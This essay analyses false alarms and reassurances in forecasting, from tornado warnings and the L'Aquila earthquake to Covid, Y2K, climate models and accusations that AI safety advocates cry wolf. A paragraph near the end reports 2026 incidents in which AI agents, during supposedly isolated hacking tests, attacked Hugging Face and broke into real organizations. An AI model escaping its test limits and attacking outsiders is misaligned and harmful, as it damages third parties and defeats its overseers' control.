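Forecasters took the danger of false alarms seriously anyway. In April 2011, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama in one day, despite good warnings. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham had been false, and James Spann, a television meteorologist there, had "no doubt" that the false alarms had killed people. The National Weather Service began to wait for stronger evidence before issuing warnings. The top three rows below come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and the bottom two follow from them if each warning covers one tornado.

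| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that were false alarms | 73% | 70% |
| Tornadoes that had a warning | 75% | 58% |
| Average notice | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| False alarms for every 100 tornadoes | about 203 | about 135 |
| Unwarned tornadoes in every 100 | 25 | 42 |

The false-alarm ratio hardly changed, while the number of false alarms fell by a third. But 17 more of every 100 tornadoes came without a warning, or one more for every four false alarms avoided. Harold Brooks of the National Severe Storms Laboratory told The Christian Science Monitor that the forecasters' skill hadn't changed, only their threshold for issuing warnings.

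The trade was good if an unwarned tornado does less than four times as much harm as a false alarm, including any harm the false alarm does to trust. Many of the missed tornadoes were probably weak ones over open fields, which helps the case for the change. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But he and Sutter had concluded in their study that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse, because the two effects were about the same size.

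### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting on a warning costs $C$, and that acting avoids a loss of $L$ if the event comes. The event has probability $p$. Acting costs $C$ whatever happens, while doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so it is better to act whenever

$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

If the loss is a hundred times the cost of responding, $C$, the threshold is 1%. At that threshold, a hundred warnings bring 99 false alarms and one real event. Responding to all of them costs $100C$ and avoids one loss of $100C$, so people break even at 99 false alarms per real event and come out ahead with fewer.

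Tornado warnings pass this test easily, even for a single household. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion. That is about $11.50 an hour, so half an hour in the basement costs about $6 per person. If one warning in four is right, and a tornado hits one house in a thousand in the county, a given house has one chance in 4,000 of being hit during a warning. Sheltering is then worth $6 if it would prevent $24,000 of harm when the house is hit. With a life valued at $10 million, it only has to lower one person's risk of death in a house that is hit by about a quarter of a percentage point.

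The simple rule assumes that a false alarm does nothing to the next warning. If each one also costs $K$ in lost attention later, a warning is worth giving only when

$$pL>C+(1-p)K,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C+K}{L+K}.$$

With $C=1$, $L=100$ and $K=4$, the threshold rises from 1% to 4.8%, and the number of false alarms worth accepting falls from 99 to about 20. The tornado researchers are in effect arguing about the size of $K$. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that $K$ is substantial, while Lim's suggest that it is close to zero.

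### What AI safety advocates are supposed to have said

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo made the broader charge that people had once feared trains and electricity in the same way.

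Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, looked into both claims and found no credible prediction that trains or electricity would end the world. Doctors did once speculate that rail travel drove passengers insane, but that false alarm was about a much smaller danger. The fear about the Large Hadron Collider was a closer match, because a few outsiders thought the particle accelerator would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that the collider was safe, however, while many leading AI researchers share the fears about AI.

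To test Roose's charge, she asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that met her standard. As she admits, this search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and her followers tend to agree with her. Still, her opponents need only a few good examples to prove their point, and the accusations she collected cited none. The following are cases that people do bring up.

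| Case | What was actually said | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI delayed release over misinformation and similar misuse | It was never a forecast of catastrophe |
| Open letter for a six-month pause, 2023 | Gave no date for a disaster | It can't fail as a forecast |
| The Future Society, a non-profit, 2023 | Models trained with $10^{23}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned | The lower limit was too low |
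| StopAI, a protest group | Reportedly, that any model above $10^{23}$ FLOP risked sudden extinction | Closest to a false alarm, but unconfirmed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Open until 2043 |

The release of GPT-2, an early language model, was delayed over concerns about misuse, not the end of the world. One could call those concerns a false alarm. But a delay of some months does little harm, so by the cost-loss rule even a small chance of serious misuse would have justified it.

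The limits on computation are harder to defend. GPT-3 had already reached the Future Society's lower limit in 2020, and by the time of the report Meta had released a model above it that anyone could download. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a mistake but not a failed prediction, because a proposal to regulate isn't a forecast. That defense works for modest precautions. Someone who sees a 1% chance of disaster can consistently ask for an outside audit. The Future Society also wanted developers to stop work on models they couldn't prove trustworthy, or even withdraw them. Those measures are far more drastic, so a higher probability of disaster is needed to justify them. When people demand a drastic precaution, their audience can reasonably conclude that they think the danger is fairly likely.

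Her standard is also lenient toward anyone who never gives a date. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give one, which she says is either to his credit or an enormous cop-out, depending on one's point of view. She does set a deadline for her own side, and thinks it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years.

### How many false alarms are too many

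Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks that people who rush to deny accusations of crying wolf concede that a single failed warning would be shameful. In the fable, she argues, if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless trip up the hill, the village should want up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf. She adds that the boy was lying, whereas people now accuse anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out fine of crying wolf.

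The public is divided on this too. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. An AI researcher who considers her warning reasonable can't assume that her audience will agree.

Grace's arithmetic leaves out $K$ and assumes that everyone has the same amount to lose. One commenter objected that the shepherd's neighbors may not. Suppose a wolf would do the shepherd a hundred times as much harm as giving a warning, but would do his neighbors only ten times as much harm as running up the hill. If one alarm in 20 is real, he is right to shout and they are right to stay at home. An AI company asked to pause is in roughly the neighbors' position, since it would bear much of the cost while everybody shared the benefit.

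Grace also points out that an alarmist could excuse any number of failed warnings by saying that each event was unlikely. She wants predictions recorded in detail and scored, which would require people who issue warnings to give probabilities.

### Warnings before an unknown threshold

Repeated warnings are sometimes reasonable even when every one so far has been wrong. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient is trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had claimed only that some dose would be fatal, without claiming to know which.

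Alexander sees the same mistake in the argument over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of very large AI models. By his account, opponents said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, then $10^{24}$, and were now worried about $10^{25}$. He replies that AI will almost certainly become dangerous at some level, so it makes sense to check at each new level even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

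This is a good defense of testing, but each safe release should also strengthen the sceptic's case somewhat. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no amount of computation makes AI dangerous. Otherwise the danger starts at one of five levels of computation, each with a 10% chance.

| Levels passed safely | Chance that the next level is dangerous | Chance that no level is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
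| 2 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

After four safe dose levels, the doctor has more reason to worry about the next one than about any before it, but it is also much more likely that there was never any danger. Alexander's drug example hides this second effect because everybody already knows that any drug is toxic at some dose. He treats it as nearly as certain that AI will eventually become dangerous, which many of his opponents would dispute.

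Alexander doesn't excuse every repeated warning. If someone says before each election that one party will abolish democracy, and the party keeps winning without doing so, people should take the warnings less seriously. The risk doesn't increase from one election to the next the way it does with a rising dose.

### The price of a quiet outcome

How much a warner should lose when nothing happens depends on the probability she gave. Suppose that one person says a new AI system has a 10% chance of causing some specific disaster, and a rival says 1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the odds that the first person has the better view of the matter should be multiplied by

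$$\frac{1-0.10}{1-0.01}\approx0.909.$$

One quiet outcome lowers her odds by about 9%. After ten independent quiet outcomes, her odds are $0.909^{10}$, or about 39%, of what they were, so a listener who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now give her a 28% chance. Successive AI models from the same few companies aren't independent, so ten quiet releases should lower her odds by less than that.

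The next table compares people who gave other probabilities with the same rival, who said 1% every time. The last column adds an eleventh case in which the disaster does happen.

| Probability given each time | Odds left after one quiet outcome | After ten | After ten, and then the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 90% | 181% |
| 10% | 91% | 39% | 386% |
| 50% | 51% | 0.1% | 5% |

Someone who said 10% each time ends up with almost four times the odds she started with, because she gave the disaster ten times the probability her rival did. For someone who said 50%, the odds stay below where they started even after the disaster comes. So AI safety advocates can stay credible through many quiet years if they give modest probabilities, but through very few if they sound certain. The laboratory experiments with icy roads are consistent with this, since people kept more trust in forecasts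 that had stated their uncertainty.

Warnings that AI agents might escape their limits and attack outsiders came true in 2026. METR reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack the previous month on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. Warnings of human extinction have not come true so far, and Roose's remark that new systems keep not ending the world still holds.

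The incidents may still be indirect evidence for the larger warning, depending on how much more likely they were if advanced AI is hard to control than if the companies were merely careless with their tests. Carelessness would explain a good deal. If the incidents were twice as likely under the first explanation, a warner whose odds had fallen to 39% of their starting value would raise them to 77% of that value.

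## The L'Aquila earthquake: reassurance followed by disaster

AI safety advocates are accused of warning too often, but telling people they are safe is also a forecast. In 2009, after months of tremors in the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official said there was no danger. Within days, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. A court later sentenced the official and six scientists to six years in prison.

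### From the tremors to the earthquake

Tremors around L'Aquila became more frequent in January 2009, and schools evacuated after some of the stronger ones. The fullest scientific account is *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), by the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a group of ten geoscientists whom the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department appointed after the disaster. According to the report, Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon, a radioactive gas. At least two of his predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. The commission interviewed him and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

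On 30 March the area had its strongest tremor so far, of magnitude 4.1. The next day the Civil Protection Department called a meeting in L'Aquila of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government on hazards. The experts thought a strong shock like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, though they couldn't rule it out absolutely. They also saw no reason to call a series of small tremors "a sure precursor" of a large one. That was true, but residents couldn't learn from it whether the tremors had made a large earthquake more likely.

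Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, went much further in public. He said there was no danger and that scientists kept confirming to him that the situation was favorable because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. The remark appears among the charges in the *Motivazione*, trial judge Marco Billi's written reasons for the verdict.

The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, hours after two tremors of magnitude 3.9 and 3.5. It destroyed about 20,000 buildings or left them uninhabitable. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, people in L'Aquila traditionally left their homes after a strong shock, and Billi concluded that false reassurance had led them to give up this precaution.

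| Source | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Giuliani | An earthquake is coming, judging by radon | At least two false alarms |
| The experts | A strong shock is unlikely soon but not impossible | Consistent with what happened, though little help to residents |
| De Bernardinis | There is no danger | Wrong |

### What the courts punished

After 31 hearings, Billi convicted all seven defendants of manslaughter in October 2012. News stories often reported that their crime was failing to predict an earthquake. Mackinnon (2014), for example, opens by saying that scientists "faced jail for failing to predict" it, and explains only in the next paragraph that the court had convicted them of negligently downplaying the risk. ZME Science (2015) reports that Billi denied convicting the defendants for failing to predict the earthquake and said that they had failed to carry out their legal duties.

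The defendants were charged with making an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. Neither accusation assumes that anyone could have predicted the date. The risk from an earthquake also depends on how many people live in the area and how weak their buildings are, and experts can assess both at any time. Italy's official 2004 hazard model had already placed L'Aquila in one of the country's most dangerous zones.

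The prosecution also had to show that the reassurance had caused deaths. It argued that De Bernardinis's statements persuaded residents to sleep indoors (Live Science, *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*). The charges covered 37 deaths, and Billi examined them household by household, relying partly on what relatives remembered. He found a causal link for 29 deaths and none for the other eight. It is difficult to prove that a televised remark kept a particular person indoors, and the courts approached the question differently. Billi drew on a theory from social psychology about how shared ideas shape behavior, whereas the appeal judges relied on common experience (Crispi, 2018, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*).

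In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six scientists. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, the court cleared De Bernardinis over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. A year later Italy's highest court upheld both the acquittals and his conviction.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

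Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003). GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes a 1975 experiment in which students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Four groups each learned of a different ending (a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement), and a fifth learned of none. All five then said how likely they would have thought each ending beforehand.

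Fischhoff found that people assigned a higher probability to whichever ending they had read about, even if it was false, and that they were mostly unaware of doing so. FORRT's record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of the study, in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them in 2025. The failures are a reason not to treat this one study as decisive, though they don't refute hindsight bias in general.

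Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when everyone agrees on what the risks were. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate on a heart patient. People rated the decision as worse when told that the patient had died than when told that he had survived, although the stated risk was the same.

People judging the tremors before the earthquake are prone to hindsight bias. The tremors are now called foreshocks, but the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting points out that nobody can apply that label until the main shock has happened. In *Hindsight bias*, a later account of his work, Fischhoff recalls being strongly influenced by a book about Pearl Harbor, which showed how people blamed an American commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

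*Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) attributes the L'Aquila verdict to the same bias, suggesting that the court expected the experts to have known more than they could have. That seems plausible for the scientists. Billi knew the outcome when he concluded that lives could have been saved, as did the relatives who testified about what the victims would have done without the reassurance.

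But hindsight can't fully explain the convictions. The appeal judges also knew about the earthquake, and they acquitted six of the seven. Billi found no causal link for eight deaths, so he did more than infer guilt from the collapsed buildings.

The reassurance was also wrong based on what was known on 31 March, before the earthquake. Small tremors can't do much to drain the energy of a large earthquake, because each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. On the local scale, the strongest earlier tremor measured 4.1 and the main earthquake 5.9, so the main earthquake released roughly 500 times as much energy. Earthquakes also cluster in time, so a burst of them is usually a reason to raise the estimated risk, even if it remains low.

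Outcome bias comes closer to explaining why De Bernardinis went on trial at all. If the tremors had died away, his remark would have been just as unfounded, but few people would have remembered it. However, manslaughter requires a death, so whether there is a crime depends on the outcome, and his prosecution doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly.

### What an honest statement might have said

The chance of a large earthquake on any one night was very small. Blitz Quotidiano reports that another judge in L'Aquila cited an expert's estimate that the area has such an earthquake about every 325 years. That is about one chance in 119,000 per night. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting says that short-term probabilities can vary by orders of magnitude but typically stay below 1% per day. Even if the tremors had raised the risk a hundredfold, the chance would have been only about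 one in 1,200 per night.

The earthquake killed about 300 people and displaced about 65,000, so a person in the affected area had very roughly a one in 220 chance of dying if the earthquake came. If the chance of an earthquake was one in 1,200, the risk of death was about one in 260,000 per night. If a life is worth $10 million, as in the earlier calculation for tornadoes, avoiding that risk is worth about $40. Some people would sleep in a car for $40 and others would not. For someone in a house ten times as dangerous as average, leaving would be worth about $400.

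An official could therefore have truthfully told people that the risk was low but higher than usual, and that it depended heavily on their building. People in weak houses would have had good reason to keep going outside after strong shocks. De Bernardinis gave everyone the same answer, which left them no reason to take even an easy precaution.

### If only the disasters count

The trial began only because an earthquake followed the tremors. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use L'Aquila as an example of a wider problem. If people check forecasts only after disasters, the forecaster who always predicts disaster will look best.

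Suppose there are 1,100 bursts of tremors, and a large earthquake follows 20 of them. A skilled forecaster gives a 10% chance of a large earthquake after 100 of the bursts and a 1% chance after the other 1,000. Ten bursts in each group are followed by one, so her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. An alarmist says 90% every time, and a reassuring official always says 0%.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 1,100 cases | Brier score, 20 disasters only | Logarithmic score, all cases |
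|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.017 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Always 90% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 2.26 |
| Always 0% | 0.018 | 1.00 | infinite |

The alarmist does terribly across all the cases, but if you count only the disasters, he looks almost perfect and the skilled forecaster looks incompetent. Someone who remembers only the earthquake of 6 April could make the same mistake about Giuliani, who had predicted earthquakes, by forgetting his two false alarms.

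Forecasters normally get their best expected Brier score by announcing what they believe. But if people check forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is $q$ and announces $p$ has an expected penalty of $q(1-p)^2$. That is smallest at $p=1$, whatever she believes, so her best strategy is always to announce that disaster is certain. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same incentive: an exaggerated forecast brings no penalty if there is no disaster, and great credit if there is one.

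Lerch and colleagues found the effect in a simulation where forecasters predict a quantity instead of a yes-or-no event. One forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance, and another added a large constant to that forecaster's predictions. Over 10,000 cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the well-informed forecaster and 6.96 for the exaggerator. Among the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator did better, with an average of 1.61 against 2.12. The effect disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, because a good forecaster then predicts the extreme cases too, but large earthquakes are almost impossible to predict.

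One remedy is to check calibration, which means grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Lerch and colleagues also recommend scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes but still count what the forecaster said about them when none occurred. In their simulation, these rules ranked the well-informed forecaster first again.

The table also shows that, over all cases, the official who always says 0% has nearly the same Brier score as the skilled forecaster, because earthquakes are so rare. Only the logarithmic score adequately penalizes him for ruling out something that happened 20 times. A reassuring official can therefore build up an excellent record between disasters without any skill.

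Courts can create the opposite incentive. After a deadly landslide at Sarno in 1998, Italy's highest court held that a careful official should imagine the most destructive course events could take. An official who followed that rule strictly would have to warn constantly. The court retreated from the rule when it upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to the legal scholar Domenico Notaro in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), a round table on the L'Aquila case. It accepted limits on how destructive an event an official should be expected to foresee. Notaro approves of the change but doubts it goes far enough, because the court still thought a mere possibility of harm could create a duty to take precautions.

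### Who answers for a reassurance

The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting uses the term "anti-alarm" for a definite statement that no earthquake will come. In the warning table, an anti-alarm and silence both count as "no warning", and an earthquake after either is an unwarned event. But an anti-alarm can lead people to give up habits they would have kept if officials had said nothing, such as going outside after a strong shock. An official therefore needs stronger evidence to give an anti-alarm than to stay silent.

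Giuliani's false alarms probably made officials more tempted to declare the city safe, because they wanted to calm frightened residents. They could have rejected his method without doing so. The commission recommended giving the public regular, authoritative probabilities, partly because rumors and amateur predictions spread when officials publish nothing.

Billi attributed De Bernardinis's television interview to the expert commission, and Physics World reports that he faulted the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation". He said Guido Bertolaso, the head of the Civil Protection Department, had ordered the operation. Bertolaso, who later appointed the international commission, was not among the seven defendants. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, told Eos after the appeal that it was "simplistic" to place all responsibility for public communication on De Bernardinis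 and his department.

The appeal court's division of blame nevertheless matches the forecasts fairly well. The experts had called a strong shock unlikely without ruling it out, but De Bernardinis told the public there was no danger. The best argument for sharing the blame is his claim that he was repeating what scientists had told him. Experts who know that an official is overstating their confidence ought to correct him publicly, even if the law doesn't punish them for staying silent. They might also avoid the word "unlikely", since the experiments on credibility suggest that many people hear it as "it won't happen".

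Scientific bodies condemned the 2012 convictions because they feared that experts would stop advising governments, according to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. The acquittals reduced that danger, at least for experts who state their uncertainty. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022) reports that in October 2022 a judge in a civil case found some of the victims 30% at fault for their own deaths. The ruling was still open to appeal, but it is hard to reconcile with the criminal case, in which the courts convicted an official for persuading people that they could safely stay indoors.

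## Epidemic, climate and year-2000 forecasts that depended on what people did

In L'Aquila, an official's reassurance persuaded some people to stay indoors, where they died. A warning, by contrast, can prevent the disaster it predicts if people believe it and act in time. The forecaster then seems to have raised a false alarm.

Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10% chance if people do. An expert who announces 80% correctly describes the risk of doing nothing. But if people act, the disaster doesn't happen nine times out of ten, and each time her forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64.

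She could instead forecast what will actually happen, allowing for how people react to her forecast. Say the chance that they act equals the probability $p$ that she announces. An accurate forecast then has to satisfy

$$p=0.1p+0.8(1-p),$$

which gives about 47%. Her expected Brier score improves from 0.50 to 0.25, but the chance of disaster nearly doubles, from 24% to 47%, because fewer people act. And sometimes no accurate number exists. If people act only on hearing 50% or more, any lower forecast leaves an 80% chance of disaster and any higher one leaves 10%.

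A conditional forecast avoids this problem. The expert can give an 80% chance if nobody acts and a 10% chance if people do. But the forecast is hard to judge afterwards, because observers see the outcome under only one of those conditions.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues estimated how many people Covid-19 might kill in Great Britain and the United States. Their paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), is usually called Report 9, after its place in a series from Imperial College London. They adapted a simulation of pandemic influenza in which individuals meet at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

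| What people do | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even out of private caution | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: isolate the sick, quarantine their households, keep older people apart | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression: distancing for everyone, on and off for two years | 5,600–120,000 | no separate figures |

Ferguson and colleagues called the do-nothing case "unlikely" and thought people would very probably change their behavior without being ordered to. Medical Brief reported that, according to people involved in the decision, the study helped change the British government's position. Within days Britain closed its schools and told people to stay at home.

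Some early press coverage, such as The Standard's *How UK US is ramping up efforts to flatten the curve*, explained that the figure of 510,000 deaths assumed no interventions and no change in behavior. Critics of the lockdowns later left out this condition and quoted 510,000 and 2.2 million as failed predictions. But the condition never held, so the actual death counts could not show whether either number was right.

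The suppression figures are a fairer test, since Britain imposed and lifted restrictions as the epidemic rose and fell. Official counts of Covid-19 deaths passed 150,000 within two years, more than the highest suppression figure of 120,000. The model was therefore too optimistic under the condition closest to what happened. The comparison is rough because Britain didn't follow the model's rules for when to start and stop distancing, more infectious variants appeared, and vaccines, which the simulation left out, saved many lives in the second year.

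There are sound criticisms of Report 9, though the famous one isn't among them. Its baseline assumes no voluntary caution, so the gap between 510,000 and 250,000 deaths overstates what government orders could achieve, since some people would have saved lives by choosing to stay at home. The report showed how the do-nothing total changed with infectiousness, from 410,000 to 550,000, but not how it changed with the fatality rate, which had a range of 0.4% to 1.4%. If deaths rise in proportion to that rate, the total could have been anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000.

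Some other inputs were little better than informed guesses, such as the assumption that half of households would comply with quarantine. Programmers also complained about the code. Messy code doesn't by itself make a number wrong, but Imperial College hadn't published the code when ministers used the results, which made the work harder to check. The British government later described the paper as the best assessment of the evidence at the time, which defends it as reasonable without claiming it was accurate.

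### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on preparations range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*.

The official American forecast was milder than people tend to remember. In March 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem told Americans to expect "a bump in the road" and no major or lasting breakdown of essential services, according to Internet Scout's summary of its report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The committee expected the worst trouble abroad and worried particularly about Russian nuclear power and missile systems. It complained in the report that even reputable news sources either dwelt on a few survivalists or dismissed the problem as a hoax to sell technology.

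Little went badly wrong when the year 2000 began. A ground station for American spy satellites stopped processing data for some hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said there had been more problems overseas than the press reported, because many people were too embarrassed to talk about them (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

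A quiet New Year in 2000 in a well-prepared country could mean that the repairs had worked or that there had never been much danger, and it gives little reason to favor either explanation. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger was real. If it was, she expects a 90% chance of a quiet night in a prepared country and a 20% chance in an unprepared one. If it wasn't, she expects a quiet night in both. A quiet night would then lower her belief in the danger from 50% to 47% if the country was prepared, and to 17% if it was not.

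So the argument moved to countries such as Russia and Italy, which had spent far less and also escaped disaster. Sceptics said this proved the money was wasted, and it does count against the forecast of the Senate committee, which had expected the worst abroad. Defenders replied that these countries relied less on computers, could use repairs that others had already paid for, and hid their failures. The last reply is weak for large failures, because a country might hide a faulty billing system but could hardly hide a national blackout. The first is stronger, because countries that relied less on computers also had less reason to prepare, so they weren't a fair sample of what would have happened elsewhere with as little spending.

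Nobody had measured the difference in preparation well, either, which weakens the comparison for both sides. The Senate committee had found it "very difficult to get acceptable assessments from foreign countries".

Engineers could check more directly by setting the clock on a test system forward to 2000 and seeing whether it failed, which showed what an unrepaired program would have done. But outsiders had trouble learning the results. The committee found that rumors of massive test failures were gross misstatements, and that companies worried about their image played down real problems.

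Even if the Y2K danger was real, that wouldn't justify everything spent on it. A House subcommittee decided that the federal government hadn't wasted the more than $8 billion it spent. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that the subcommittee inferred this from how much private companies had spent, without investigating waste. But companies, like officials, can overspend because nobody wants to be responsible for the one system that fails. Slate faults the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), subtitled "Crisis Averted", for avoiding any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent, and found that nobody had looked into it since. People who had worried about the bug mostly "slouched away in shame", though some of them may have been right.

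### Climate projections and the emissions that occurred

A projection of future warming combines an assumption about how much people will emit with a model of how the climate responds to those emissions. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated the two in order to grade models published between 1970 and 2007.

They compared the projected warming with the observed warming over the same years, as any critic would. They also compared warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it gives off, measured in watts per square meter, and greenhouse gases are its main human cause. If temperature rises by $\Delta T$ while forcing rises by $\Delta F$, the implied response to a doubling of carbon dioxide is

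$$F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F},$$

where $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from one doubling, about 3.7 watts per square meter.

Suppose a model predicted 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, but people emitted less than expected, so forcing rose by only 1.0 watt and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The temperature forecast was 50% too high, but the model was right that the climate would warm by 0.6°C per watt.

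Hausfather and colleagues found that 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on temperature alone, and 14 were after allowing for the actual forcing. This adjustment matters for James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection. His middle scenario overstated the warming considerably, partly because it assumed fast growth in methane and in gases that damage the ozone layer. Countries had just agreed to cut the ozone-damaging gases in a 1987 treaty.

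The adjustment can also count against a model. A model that assumed 0.5 watts of forcing and predicted 0.6°C of warming would have matched the temperature in the example exactly, but only because it was twice as sensitive as the real climate and assumed half the emissions that occurred. Comparing warming with forcing reveals that these two errors cancelled out. This is probably the best evidence that the method is fair, since an excuse would only improve a model's score.

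*Simply put* (2023), a blog post on the study, quotes its reasoning that climate modelers "cannot be expected to accurately project future emissions", which depend on human behavior, technology and economic growth. McKitrick (2020), who criticizes climate models, also treats emissions as external to the model. Somebody is still responsible for the emissions forecast. A town deciding in 1990 how high to build a sea wall needed to know the actual future temperature, and a model that correctly calculated warming from the wrong emissions would have misled it.

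One weakness of the test is that scientists know past forcing only approximately, and the wider the uncertainty, the easier it is for a projection to count as consistent. But the modelers couldn't choose a convenient value, because the IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart of these comparisons, uses forcing estimates from a separate study published in 2018, long after the projections. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concludes that models get things right "for mostly the right reasons". The comparison with forcing supports that conclusion much better than the temperature record alone could.

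### When the condition becomes an excuse

The climate test works because the modelers stated in advance how warming depends on emissions, and because other people can measure emissions and forcing without using temperature records. The epidemic and year-2000 forecasts meet these requirements less well.

| | What the forecast depended on | Whether anyone could measure it separately | Whether the forecast covered what people did |
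|---|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Emissions | Yes, with some uncertainty | Yes, through the response to forcing |
| Report 9 | Restrictions and private caution | Partly, for example from data on travel | Roughly, in the suppression figures |
| Year-2000 problem | Repairs | Poorly, especially abroad | For the United States, where the committee assumed repairs would continue |

Someone who says the year-2000 repairs must have worked because nothing failed is using the outcome to judge whether the forecast's condition was met. No result could prove them wrong, because they would take a disaster as evidence that people had repaired too little and the absence of one as evidence that people had repaired enough. A forecast also becomes impossible to disprove when the forecaster adds the condition after the deadline or makes it so strict that it never holds.

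Another test is whether the forecaster would apply the condition to her successes. If she would have claimed a hit despite a short interruption, she can't use the same interruption to excuse a miss. Tetlock's experts, who cited outside shocks mainly after their forecasts had failed, would often have struggled to pass this test.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 the group behind AI 2027 said that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, for example without a government slowing it. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says this hadn't been clear before. The group's supporting documents had implied an adjustment for such slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some were assuming the opposite.

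Announcing the condition before the forecasts come due is legitimate, and the group applied it "from now on". The group can't use it to rescue the earlier forecasts, which readers reasonably took as predictions of what would happen. The condition is also too strict if taken literally. Some company will always be holding something back out of caution or because of a law, so a forecaster could always say that development had gone slower than feasible.

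By November the group was using a looser condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The condition still needs a number for "substantial", such as how many months of the largest training runs companies would have to give up.

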